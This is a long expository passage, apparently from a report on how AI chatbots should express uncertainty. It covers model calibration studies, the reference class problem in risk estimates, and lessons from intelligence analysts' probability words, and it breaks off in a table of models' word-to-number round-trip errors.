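The form in which a model is asked to answer can greatly affect how often it overstates its certainty. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, 300 puzzles whose clues left the answer open. For example, a stamp is in one of three cases and the clues rule out only one. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of the puzzles when it answered in a sentence and could write "might" instead of "is", in 27% when it could reply "I don't know", and in 80% when it had to give a confidence score from 1 to 5.

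Larger models may do better, and the prompt for the score was ambiguous. A 5 could mean certainty that the stamp is in the yellow case, or certainty that the clues don't settle where it is. But other evidence suggests that the score was separate from whatever produced the cautious words. The researchers strengthened 20 patterns of activity inside the model that help it express uncertainty. This corrected 32 of 34 errors in the sentences but only 1 of 241 in the scores.

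Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* that a number in the text of an answer may report an estimate from a separate method, or the model may make the estimate and express it in the same step. Designers need to know which they are showing, because evidence that one method is reliable doesn't show that another is.

### The model's track record as a reference class

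Checking a credence takes a set of similar predictions, as Section 1 explained. For a confidence score of 85%, that set is the model's other answers marked 85%, and for a forecast it is the model's other forecasts at the same level. This track record is the number's reference class. In symbols, a model's stated confidence is calibrated if, for every level p,

P(correct | stated confidence = p) = p

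Suppose someone collects 100 answers that a chatbot marked 80% and finds only 60 correct. The model is overconfident by 20 percentage points at this level. A user who sees "80%" on another answer of the same sort should put its chance of being right at about 60%. Luck is unlikely to explain the gap, because the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 50% to 69%. With only 10 answers, 6 of them correct, the interval would run from 31% to 83%, and the model might be perfectly calibrated.

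The Brier score puts a price on this overconfidence. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. For these 100 answers it is

(60 × 0.2² + 40 × 0.8²) / 100 = 0.28

Had the model written 60% each time, the score would have been 0.24.

The total can hide large differences between subjects. Suppose 50 of the answers were about geography, with 45 correct, and 50 were about skin conditions, with 15 correct. For the person with the mole, an answer given as "80%" likely would then be right about 30% of the time. A chatbot's overall record is a poor guide for medical users if most of it comes from other subjects, just as a base rate for all patients can be for one group of them.

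Badly calibrated scores can still be useful for ranking answers. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a leading model estimated its chances of resolving open conjectures in geometry. Its average estimate across 87 problems was 62%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved only 9. Even so, if we pick one solved and one unsolved problem at random, there is a 71% chance that the solved one had the higher estimate. A researcher could use these estimates to decide which problem to try first. But a lay user with one question and one score has nothing to rank, so they need the score to be accurate as a probability.

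### How well calibrated models are in 2026

AI forecasts of public events are now nearly as accurate as those of the best human forecasters. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, which are programs built on language models. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded in 2026 that AI models had probably caught up with elite forecasters on its own benchmark, ForecastBench.

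These comparisons measure how accurate the forecasts were overall. They don't show separately whether events given a 30% chance happened 30% of the time, although a forecaster whose probabilities were far off would struggle to score so well.

A chatbot answering a lay user also works under harder conditions than the team of bots. In Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, the best single bot scored 4.51 points below the professionals, while the team of ten scored 1.25 points below them. None of the bots that Metaculus itself ran, all with the same simple prompt, reached the top ten. Even that prompt included background, a news summary and exact rules for deciding whether the event had happened, and it required the model to write down how much time was left. A user who asks "Will my mole be OK?" hasn't defined the event or the time window.

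The evidence on stated confidence is more mixed. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 four-option multiple-choice questions. They covered spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with Brier scores of 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

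Someone who guesses at random and always states 25% confidence would score 0.1875 on average. Five of the 15 models did worse. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367, although it was one of Google's newest models. Companies often use small, cheap models like this one in their products, so users may learn little about the chatbot they have from a good result for a company's best model.

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of how models answer questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated 90–100% confidence in almost all its answers. Its confidence averaged about 98%, but only about 82% of the answers were correct. Scores that are almost always near 98% also don't let users tell an unreliable answer from a reliable one. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the standard version of the test and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

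Results for one task don't carry over to another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The three best models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, had average gaps of 12 or 13 percentage points, but at GPT-5.2's highest confidence level the gap was less than one point. A user could have relied on GPT-5.2's top score on this task, though relying on GPT-5.6-sol's top score in the question-answering audit would have been a mistake.

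The most accurate model does not always give the best confidence scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered the most questions correctly in ConfidenceBench, but Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly better calibrated. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026), which used models to extract facts from police reports of road crashes, also found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and concluded that users cannot infer calibration from the vendor or the interface. Companies replace their models every few months, and each new model needs its own calibration record.

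A designer who wants a chatbot to show "85%" needs accuracy results for the same model, the same method of producing the score and similar questions. Without them, the designer doesn't know how often answers marked 85% are right. If the results show that answers marked 80% are correct 60% of the time, the chatbot can show 60% instead, as long as someone keeps checking that the correction still holds.

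### What users assume when there is no number

Leaving the score out can also mislead users, because they judge the answer's accuracy anyway. Steyvers and colleagues showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o without any confidence score, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The first 122 participants, who saw explanations in the models' usual style, generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

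They were also poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Given one of each, they would rate the correct one higher only about 59–60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' token-based confidence was higher for the correct answer 75–78% of the time. So that confidence contained information about which answers were doubtful that the models' explanations did not convey.

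The choice of questions may account for part of the overestimate. The researchers selected them to cover different levels of model confidence roughly evenly, and the models got only about half of the multiple-choice questions right. Participants who expected the accuracy they knew from everyday use would have been too optimistic about these answers, even if they were right about the answers chatbots usually give. The choice of questions wouldn't explain why participants had such trouble telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

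The other 179 participants saw explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". These openings strongly affected people's confidence that the answer was correct. Long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) also made people more confident than short ones (24 to 34 words), but no better at spotting errors. A designer who adds a paragraph to explain a doubtful answer may therefore make it more convincing.

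Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings for which the opening matched the model's token-based confidence, such as "I am not sure" on a low-confidence answer. In this subset, people's estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation using ratings already collected, with models that are now old, and training a chatbot to choose the right opening by itself is a separate problem. Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, probably because most participants knew too little about the subject to find a better answer when the model was unsure.

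## Choosing the reference class

A designer who wants an answer to give a frequency still has to decide which cases to count. Everyone belongs to many groups, and an outcome can be more common in some of them than in others. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *Objective consequentialism and the plurality of chances* (Wroński, 2020) gives the example of a university-educated white woman of 35 who lives in Boston and has to choose between two drugs. Drug A may offer women a better chance of recovery than drug B, while drug B offers white patients the better chance. She is in both groups, so which drug works better for people like her depends on whether patients are grouped by sex or by race.

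### The narrowest class with enough data

The usual advice comes from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who wrote in 1949 that we should use the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics. A narrow class ignores fewer of a person's details, but it also contains fewer cases. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, imagine an insurer estimating the chance that a customer called Alice will die within a year. The insurer will find no records of people identical to Alice in every way, so it has to include people who differ from her, and it can choose them in many ways.

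Reichenbach's rule gives no answer when two classes are equally narrow. In Wroński's example, there may be data on educated white women in Boston and on educated white women under 40, but not on women who fit both descriptions. Drug A could be better in one class and drug B in the other. Reichenbach thought the only solution was to collect data on women in both classes.

Sometimes the overlap can be worked out from existing data. Roth and Tolbert retell a puzzle about a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 10 of whom paid. Nine of the 10 boy scouts there paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. The chance that he got in without paying is 99% if we count all spectators, 10% if we count scouts and 33% if we count Canadians. These figures imply that Alfred paid, although Roth and Tolbert present the case as having no clear answer. If he had not paid, nine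 other scouts and two other Canadians would have, making 11 people when only 10 paid.

Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, argues that we can often draw a conclusion even without data on the overlap. Suppose 60% of the residents on the south side of a building own a car, and 40% of those on the third floor do. Robert lives on the south side of the third floor. Thorn considers every pair of one south-side resident and one third-floor resident, and keeps only the pairs in which both own a car or neither does. Robert paired with himself is one of these. If the two rates are r₁ and r₂, the share of the remaining pairs who own cars is

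r₁r₂ / (r₁r₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂))

For Robert this is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.24), or 50%, which seems reasonable. But the formula ignores the overall rate, which makes it unreliable for rare outcomes. Suppose a complication follows 4% of all operations, 10% of operations on smokers and 10% of operations on people with diabetes. The formula gives a smoker with diabetes a risk of only 1.2%, which is below the overall rate even though smokers and people with diabetes each have a higher risk than average.

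A risk calculator built from many patients' records combines such factors better because it can estimate how much each one adds, but the choice of class remains. Roth and Tolbert point out that equally accurate models often give the same person different predictions. Their solution works for large groups. Suppose one calculator gives 1,000 patients a 5% risk of complications and another gives the same patients 15%. A single operation can't show which is right. After all 1,000 operations, there should be about 50 complications if the first is right and 150 if the second is, so the count will show that at least one calculator is wrong. A hospital can make this check, but a chatbot company seldom learns what happened to its users.

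### Whether there is a problem to solve

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that every main interpretation of probability has its own version of the reference class problem. If so, a chatbot can't avoid the problem by presenting its number as a credence, despite Vranas's objection in Section 1 that a credence needs no reference class. If probability is a physical tendency, it depends on how we describe the set-up that has the tendency, and if it measures how strongly evidence supports a claim, it depends on which evidence we include. A credence avoids the problem only if the believer may choose any number. If it must respect the statistics, we have to say which statistics. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) likewise argues that the real difficulty with judging individual cases is deciding which facts about the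 world should constrain the probability, rather than whether to call it a credence.

Hájek suggests treating probabilities with a "given" phrase as the basic kind. We could then state the probability that John Smith will live to 61, given that he is a 50-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, without claiming that this is *the* probability of his living to 61.

In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) argues that every probability is the output of a prediction method, which reduces a situation to a few features and then turns them into a number. Different methods give different numbers, and there is no true probability for a method to get wrong, so he denies that there is a problem to solve. Even Hájek's "given" phrase doesn't determine the number, because two mortality tables can give different figures for Englishmen of 50 with tuberculosis. An answer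 should therefore name its source as well as its reference class.

Höltgen considers a method good if its predictions add up to the number of events in each set of cases we care about. He calls this calibration, in a broader sense than the one used so far, because the predictions in a set can differ. Suppose 10,000 people have an operation and 400 of them have a complication, including 180 of the 2,000 patients over 70. If the hospital tells everyone that the risk is 4%, its predictions add up to 400, which is correct and good enough for planning how many beds it needs. Among the patients over 70, they add up to only 80, less than half the real number, so the 4% figure is a poor guide for those patients.

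This changes the question from which class is correct to whose outcomes the numbers should match. That question is more useful to a designer, but someone still has to choose the set, so Höltgen has mostly shifted the problem rather than solved it. He also accepts that his defence of probabilities is weaker for someone facing a few grave decisions, such as how to treat breast cancer, because she can't expect predictions to match outcomes over so few cases. A method's good record still gives her some reason to rely on it, though she may sensibly be more cautious than someone deciding every morning whether to take an umbrella.

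Höltgen discusses the actress Angelina Jolie, who said her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%. The figure presumably came from women with the same genetic mutation. He thinks she was right to treat it as her own risk, as long as we remember that it depends on the method and that other doctors might have used other categories. An answer that mentions women with this mutation shows this dependence, which "Your risk is 87%" leaves out.

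### A procedure for choosing

Reichenbach's rule and Höltgen's question about whose outcomes matter can be combined into four steps.

1. **List the candidate classes.** Start with everyone who faces the event, then add features of the user that plausibly affect the outcome.
2. **Check the data behind each class.** Find out how many cases there are, when and where someone collected them, and whether they use the same event and time window as the user's question.
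3. **Choose the class closest to the user that still has enough cases.** There are enough if the user would make the same decision at both ends of the confidence interval.
4. **Add another class if it would change the decision.** Otherwise leave it out, because each extra figure is one more for the user to misread.

"Closest" in step 3 can't just mean sharing the most features. Roth and Tolbert describe how, at the Cosmos Club in Washington, a white woman handed the historian John Hope Franklin her coat check and ordered him to fetch her coat. Most of the club's attendants were Black and few of its members were, so race carried some statistical information. But all the attendants wore uniforms and Franklin, a member, did not, so using clothing as the reference class would have shown that he wasn't an attendant. A chatbot could make the same sort of mistake by guessing a user's race or age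 from a name instead of asking for the fact that matters.

### Worked example: the risk of a surgical complication

The following figures are illustrative. A 74-year-old woman with diabetes asks a chatbot how likely she is to have a serious complication within 30 days of an operation. The chatbot can look up the records of the 10,000 operations described above.

| Class | Operations | Complications | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
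|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 10,000 | 400 | 4 in 100 | 3.6% to 4.4% |
| Patients over 70 | 2,000 | 180 | 9 in 100 | 7.8% to 10.3% |
| Women aged 70–79 with diabetes at her hospital | 15 | 1 | 1 in 15 | 0.2% to 32% |

The last class is the closest match. Its rate of about 7% is lower than the 9% for everyone over 70, but it is based on only one complication in 15 operations. A second complication would have raised it to 13%, and having none would have made it zero. The chance of seeing exactly one complication in 15 operations is also nearly the same whether the true risk is 4% (a 34% chance) or 9% (a 36% chance). We therefore can't tell from these operations whether the women's risk is closer to that of the average patient or that of other patients over 70.

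The 4 in 100 figure has the narrowest interval, but four-fifths of the patients it is based on are 70 or younger, unlike this user. Those younger patients have a rate under 3 in 100. The best figure for this user is 9 in 100, described as the rate for patients over 70.

Suppose the records also show 14 complications per 100 operations on patients with diabetes, whatever their age. This class overlaps with the over-70s, but neither contains the other, so Reichenbach's rule doesn't determine which to use. If the woman would postpone the operation at any risk above 10%, she needs both figures. She also needs to know that there are too few patients with both risk factors to give a reliable rate, and that her own risk may be higher than either figure. If she would go ahead at any risk below 50%, the 9 in 100 figure is probably enough. Most users don't state a limit, so a practical test for whether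 to give both figures is whether a doctor would give different advice at 9% and at 14%.

### What "people like you" hides

The phrase "9 in 100 people like you" gives a frequency but doesn't specify the reference class. A user may assume that the figure accounts for her diabetes, heart health and daily walks when it is based only on her age. If the answer is worded as "9 in 100 patients over 70", she can see that it leaves those factors out.

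Naming the class still doesn't show how much its members differ. Suppose 1,600 of the 2,000 older patients were fit and 400 were frail. If 5% of the fit patients and 25% of the frail ones had a complication, that makes 80 plus 100, the same 180 complications. As in Vranas's Prozac example, no individual patient had the overall risk once fit and frail patients are counted separately. The figure of 9 in 100 is true of the class, but it is too high for the fit majority and much too low for the frail patients.

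More data can't always fix this. Burri (2022), in *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks*, imagines the owner of a pit bull called Faustus who wants to know how dangerous their walks are to other people. If dog walking causes 365 serious accidents in 365 million hours nationwide, the risk is one in a million per hour. The owner knows things about Faustus and their usual route that affect the risk, but can't quantify them. Burri concludes that such a figure usually belongs to a broader class than the one we want, and that it can be sensible to add what we know without numbers. In the surgical example, the answer could give 9 in 100 for patients over 70 and add that diabetes tends to raise the risk, without inventing a new percentage.

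### When to ask the user first

A model should ask for a personal detail before giving a figure if the detail would change the reference class, data exist for the new class, and the new figure could change what the user does. Age meets these conditions in the surgical example because it changes the rate from 4 to 9 in 100. A rain forecast always needs a location. Medical history matters when a user asks about a drug that has already given them a bad reaction, because the rate for first-time users doesn't apply to them.

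Asking for details that can't change the figure wastes the user's time and collects private information unnecessarily. It also makes the figure seem more personal than it is. If the chatbot asks for age, weight and occupation and then quotes the rate for all patients, the user will assume it used her answers.

When a user doesn't want to reply, the answer can give a rate for each group, such as 9 in 100 for patients over 70 and just under 3 in 100 for everyone else. In an emergency, the system should give advice before asking any questions. For example, it should tell someone with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance, whatever the rate of heart attacks is at their age.

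### Elections, lawsuits and other one-off events

People roughly agree on what counts as a similar case for an operation, but an election or a lawsuit has so many unusual features that every class is open to dispute. A tenant who asks whether she will win back her deposit in court could get the success rate for all claims that tenants file, or only for claims that reach a judge. The second rate leaves out cases where the landlord paid beforehand, which the tenant may count as winning. Wroński mentions that courts face the same problem when they estimate how much a drug courier smuggled over a period. They could compare him with smugglers caught at the same airport or with smugglers of the same nationality, and reach different amounts.

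Elections are also rare. A country that votes every four years holds only 20 national elections in 80 years. If the party in power won 14 of them, its success rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 46% to 88%. Even this wide interval is valid only if elections 80 years ago were the same sort of event as the next one. Narrowing the class to elections held during a recession might leave three or four.

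People can defend very different reference classes for the same question, and statistics cannot settle the disagreement in advance. The forum post *Multitudinous outside views* asks which class to use for predicting the impact of AI over the next decade. It suggests that the economist Robin Hanson would pick supposedly game-changing technologies that had not yet attracted much investment, while the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky might pick the evolution of intelligence, only faster.

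For these questions, a model should check whether several reference classes give similar rates. If the rates for three reasonable classes lie between 60% and 70%, "about two in three" is a fair summary. If they range from 20% to 70%, the model should name the classes and explain why their rates differ, because an average of 45% would hide the disagreement. Any single figure the model then gives is a forecast, and its reference class is the model's track record (see Section 3).

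### Prompting a model to start from base rates

Good human forecasters often start with a base rate and then adjust it for the details of the case. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested whether telling a model to do this makes its forecasts more accurate. They gave four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and two versions of Claude 3.5) 100 yes-or-no questions about events later that year. Each model answered every question with a plain prompt and with 37 variations.

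One variation had the model estimate how often similar events had happened and adjust from there. Another had it use frequency-based reasoning, estimating how many of 100 similar cases would have the outcome. A third had it give several reference classes. The table shows how each variation changed the Brier score, and a negative change means better forecasts. For comparison, the models' average scores were between 0.208 and 0.227, and always answering 50% would score 0.25.

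| Prompt | Change in the main analysis | Change in the simpler analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency-based reasoning | −0.014 | −0.019 |
| Base rate first | −0.011 | −0.016 |
| Several reference classes | −0.004 | −0.009 |
| Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | +0.025 |

The improvements were small, and none was statistically significant in the main analysis, which allowed for differences between questions and models, after correction for the number of prompts. In the simpler analysis, the base-rate and frequency prompts were significantly better than the plain one, but the prompt asking for several classes was not. That analysis deserves less weight because it treats four models' answers to the same question as independent.

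The Bayesian prompt made forecasts significantly worse in both analyses, although it gave much the same advice: start with an initial probability and update it on the details. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without doing it properly. Their forecasts under this prompt were also the most extreme, averaging 20 percentage points from 50%, compared with 13 for the plain prompt and 16 for the base-rate prompt. The Brier score penalizes extreme forecasts heavily when they are wrong.

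In a second experiment, the researchers combined the more promising prompts and added two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. After correction, no combination was significantly better than the plain prompt, including one that joined the base-rate and frequency instructions. Newer models may respond differently, but a designer has no reason to expect a sentence about base rates to improve accuracy much.

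Access to evidence seems to matter more. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 12 models forecast 230 events from a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes. Without tools, the models averaged about 0.76 on a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, hardly better than the 0.771 they would have got by giving every outcome the same probability. When they could search dated news articles and run calculations, all 12 improved, to an average of about 0.63. The market's prices still did better, at 0.498. The experiment didn't test base-rate prompts. But a model that can look up past cases can at least report a rate that someone has counted, whereas a rate recalled from training may be wrong and is hard to trace.

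Schoenegger and colleagues measured only accuracy, so their results don't show whether users benefit from seeing this reasoning. There is a good case for showing users the reference class, which they are best placed to correct because they know facts about themselves that the model doesn't. A 47-year-old who reads "9 in 100 patients over 70" can reply that the class doesn't fit her, but she can't tell that from "9%" alone. The answer should therefore show the class, the count, the source and any adjustment the model made for the details of the case.

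It is better for the system to show its full reasoning only to users who ask for it. A page of discarded reference classes and intermediate estimates could make a doubtful answer more convincing, as longer explanations did in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues. It would also give several percentages to a user who needs one or two.

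## Choosing between words and numbers: lessons from intelligence analysis

Once a designer has chosen a reference class, the answer can give the probability as a figure, such as "9 in 100 patients over 70", or as a verbal probability, a word or phrase for likelihood such as "unlikely". *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* points out that chatbots mostly use words. Intelligence analysts have argued about this choice since the 1950s, because their readers have to act on what they write about uncertain events.

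### "A serious possibility"

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies issued an estimate that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent sat on the Board of National Estimates, which had approved the wording. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), he recalls that a State Department official asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which shook the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

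Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant. Their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%. All had agreed to the same sentence, although some thought an attack improbable and others thought it probable.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, decided to tie words to odds. They first listed 11 phrases and put a number on each, but the distinctions were finer than the evidence in their reports could support. So they started again from the odds and kept five steps between impossibility and certainty:

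| Term | Probability | Give or take about |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

The ranges leave gaps, and no term covers 15%, for example. Kent's own usage is also slightly inconsistent. He lists "unlikely" as a synonym for "probably not", which is 30% in the table, but elsewhere he says "unlikely" means a chance of about one in four.

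Kent left "possible" out of his scale of probability words. He wanted analysts to use it only when an event was neither certain nor impossible and they couldn't estimate its odds. He also wanted them never to add a word that strengthened or weakened it, as "serious" does in "serious possibility".

Kent gave up on getting the agencies to agree on a fixed vocabulary. Some colleagues, whom he called "poets", thought that a writer on such speculative matters could convey only a general impression. Kent sided with the "mathematicians" but admitted that many readers are poets too, and will miss a precise meaning however carefully the writer expresses it. The mathematicians also disagreed about which words to use. Interpreters of aerial photographs wrote "possible" where Kent would have written "probable", and "probable" where he would have written "almost certain".

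US agencies do now share a scale. Intelligence Community Directive 203, published as ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees them. It gives analysts two sets of terms for the same seven ranges:

| First set | Second set | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
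| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive strongly discourages mixing the two sets of terms. An analyst who mixes them must add a note that they mean the same thing, because a reader who sees "likely" in one paragraph and "probable" in the next may look for a difference. Chatbots vary their vocabulary in this way, and a user comparing two treatments could think the risks differ when only the wording does.

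### Keeping likelihood apart from confidence

Directive 203 also forbids analysts to put a likelihood and a confidence level, such as "high confidence", in the same sentence. The likelihood refers to the event, while the confidence level refers to how good the basis for the judgement is. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) similarly distinguishes direct uncertainty about a fact from indirect uncertainty about the evidence behind it.

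The rule against stating a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence was a response to complaints. Such sentences confused senior readers, according to a National Intelligence University paper that ODNI released in 2024. Officials separated the two in some reports in 2013 and extended the rule to all agencies in 2015, but the paper describes confusion continuing after that. One reason is that good sources and sound reasoning affect both judgements. In the paper's example, an analyst writes that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade Freedonia tomorrow, then adds that she has low confidence in this. Her second sentence undermines the first, because weak evidence can't justify "almost certainly".

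Another solution is to use different kinds of symbol for probability and for confidence in sources. An article published by the CIA describes how the Defense Intelligence Agency began trying this in two of its main series of reports in January 1976. The agency gave the probability that a judgement was right as a percentage and its confidence in the source material as a letter, but later dropped the scheme.

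The safest lesson for a chatbot is to state the doubt in its own sentence and give the reason. For example, "About 9 in 100 patients over 70 have a serious complication within 30 days. That figure comes from one hospital, so yours may differ" is more informative than "9% (moderate confidence)". It also avoids giving users two percentages they can confuse, the problem described in Section 3.

### How far readers disagree

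On average, people understand most probability words in much the same way. Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, brought together 20 studies in which students, doctors, science writers and others put numbers on 52 expressions. For most expressions, the averages varied only modestly between studies. Mosteller and Youtz also found that, as a rule of thumb, modifiers such as "very" halve the distance to the end of the scale, so if "likely" means 70%, "very likely" means about 85%.

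But a stable average doesn't mean that readers agree. If half of every group took a word to mean 50% and the other half took it to mean 90%, each study would report an average of 70%, even though no reader chose that number.

Mosteller and Youtz single out "possible" because it has distinctly different meanings for different people. Some put it near 0% and others near 50%. Kent noticed two uses of the word in 1964. It can cover everything between impossible and certain, or it can mean a low probability, somewhere below 20%, 30% or 40%. A survey published alongside his article, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* (1964), found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other terms. If a chatbot writes "It is possible that this mole is cancerous", one user may think the risk is remote and another may think it is about 50%.

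Publishing a scale doesn't solve the problem if readers don't look at it. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 people, about half of them Australian, eight sentences from US intelligence reports, each containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". Participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the writers meant, and the researchers compared these with the ranges in Directive 203.

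| What participants saw | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| The word alone | 32% | 59% |
| The word, with a link to the scale | 39% | 64% |
| The word, with its range shown on hovering | 40% | 65% |
| The word, with its range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Overlap is a strict measure. Someone who takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, when the official range is 5–20%, scores only 53%, because the two ranges share 10 of the 19 points they cover between them. The differences between formats are more informative than the scores themselves. Only about half of the people who could click or hover to see the scale ever did, and chatbot users would probably do so less, since they have no instructions to.

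The brackets had an advantage because participants could copy the range straight into their answers. The experiment shows that people use a number when it is in front of them, but not that they understand what it refers to. For example, a reader told that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate can correctly take this as 80–95% without knowing what would count as deterioration, or by when. No group saw a number without a word, so the results can't show whether the word added anything.

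People interpret negative words less consistently than positive ones. Best estimates for "unlikely" had a standard deviation of about 21 points, compared with 13 for "likely". Word choice also influences decisions. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a treatment with "some possibility" of being effective as one whose effectiveness was "quite uncertain", even though another group had given the two phrases the same numbers. Kent warned that calling a 30% chance of something important "unlikely" will probably sound more negative than the writer intends.

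### What a word counts

A word like "likely" gives neither a number nor what the number refers to. Replacing it with "70%" supplies the number, but the reader still has to guess the reference class. Mosteller and Youtz found that "likely", "probable", "often" and "frequent" have roughly equal average numerical values, so a table of equivalents could treat them as synonyms. But they mean different things in a sentence about a drug. "You are likely to get headaches" suggests a share of patients, while "You will often get headaches" suggests a share of one patient's days.

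The reference class can even reverse the impression a word gives. On the Directive 203 scale, a complication that affects 9 in 100 patients is "very unlikely". In the European Medicines Agency's template for leaflets, a side effect that affects 9 in 100 people is "common". Both words are reasonable, because "very unlikely" describes one patient's prospects and "common" describes what happens across many patients.

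This can confuse even the people who write avalanche forecasts. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, Ebert, Miller and colleagues (2025) surveyed Scotland's professional avalanche forecasters, 19 of whom gave valid answers. The forecasters estimated how many of 100 slopes would avalanche when a forecast described triggering an avalanche as "possible", "likely" or "very likely". Their estimates for "likely" ranged from 8 to 64 slopes, and ten of the 19 chose 50 or fewer, although people usually take the word to mean more than 50%. Members of the public gave nearly the same average as the forecasters, 50 slopes against 48, but answers within each group varied enough that a writer and a reader could have very different risks in mind.

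Part of the explanation is how the researchers asked the question. When members of the public had to count slopes, 54% put "likely" at 50% or less, compared with only 16–18% when they gave a percentage chance or a degree of certainty. The forecasters answered only the question about slopes, so they might have given higher figures in another format. In a related question about danger levels, whether people counted slopes or days made no significant difference, so the lower estimates may come from having to imagine any set of cases, rather than slopes in particular.

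The danger scale also mixes two classes. A danger level describes a region of at least 50 square kilometres, but a skier wants to know about the slope in front of her. The description of the "high" level says that triggering an avalanche is likely, whereas one analysis that Ebert and colleagues cite puts the chance on a single slope at 10% at most. If the chance is exactly 10% and slopes are independent, someone who crosses eight of them has a 57% chance of triggering at least one avalanche (1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.57). On the US intelligence scale, triggering an avalanche is then "likely" for the whole tour but "very unlikely" for each slope.

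A forecaster may also call a 10% risk "likely" because it is so much higher than usual. Ebert and colleagues use accident figures to roughly estimate the average risk of triggering an avalanche at 1 in 1,000 per slope, so 10% would be a hundred times the base rate. They cite earlier research suggesting that people take "likely" to mean a lower number when an event is rare and its consequences could be severe. The word then means something closer to "much more likely than normal". Readers can't work out the number unless they know what is normal, and few users know the base rate for a drug reaction or a surgical complication.

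This leaves avalanche forecasters without a good word, because "likely" greatly exaggerates the risk on a single slope and "unlikely" would be irresponsible when a mistake can be fatal. Ebert and colleagues suggest describing how easily a skier could trigger an avalanche, or comparing the risk with that on a low-danger day. The comparison needs care, because a risk "ten times higher than yesterday" could be 1% or 50%.

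### Whether models use the words as people do

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* compares the numbers that 19 models gave for 11 expressions of probability with Mosteller and Youtz's averages for people. Each model rated each expression ten times on a scale from 0 to 100. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did and gave similar numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The biggest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people.

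The models also gave most other words higher numbers than people did. If they choose words the way they interpret them, a patient who reads "side effects are unlikely" will imagine a lower risk than the model estimated. The upward shift was about 2 points larger for negative words such as "unlikely" than for positive ones, but that difference could be due to chance. The human averages come from studies published by 1990, so part of the shift may reflect a change in how people use the words.

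A second test checked whether each model was consistent with itself. The model received a number and chose a word for it. In a separate conversation, it turned that word back into a number. If it described 20% as "unlikely" and later put "unlikely" at 26%, the error was 6 percentage points. Each model did this 150 times.

| Model | Average round-trip error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 points |
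| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 points |
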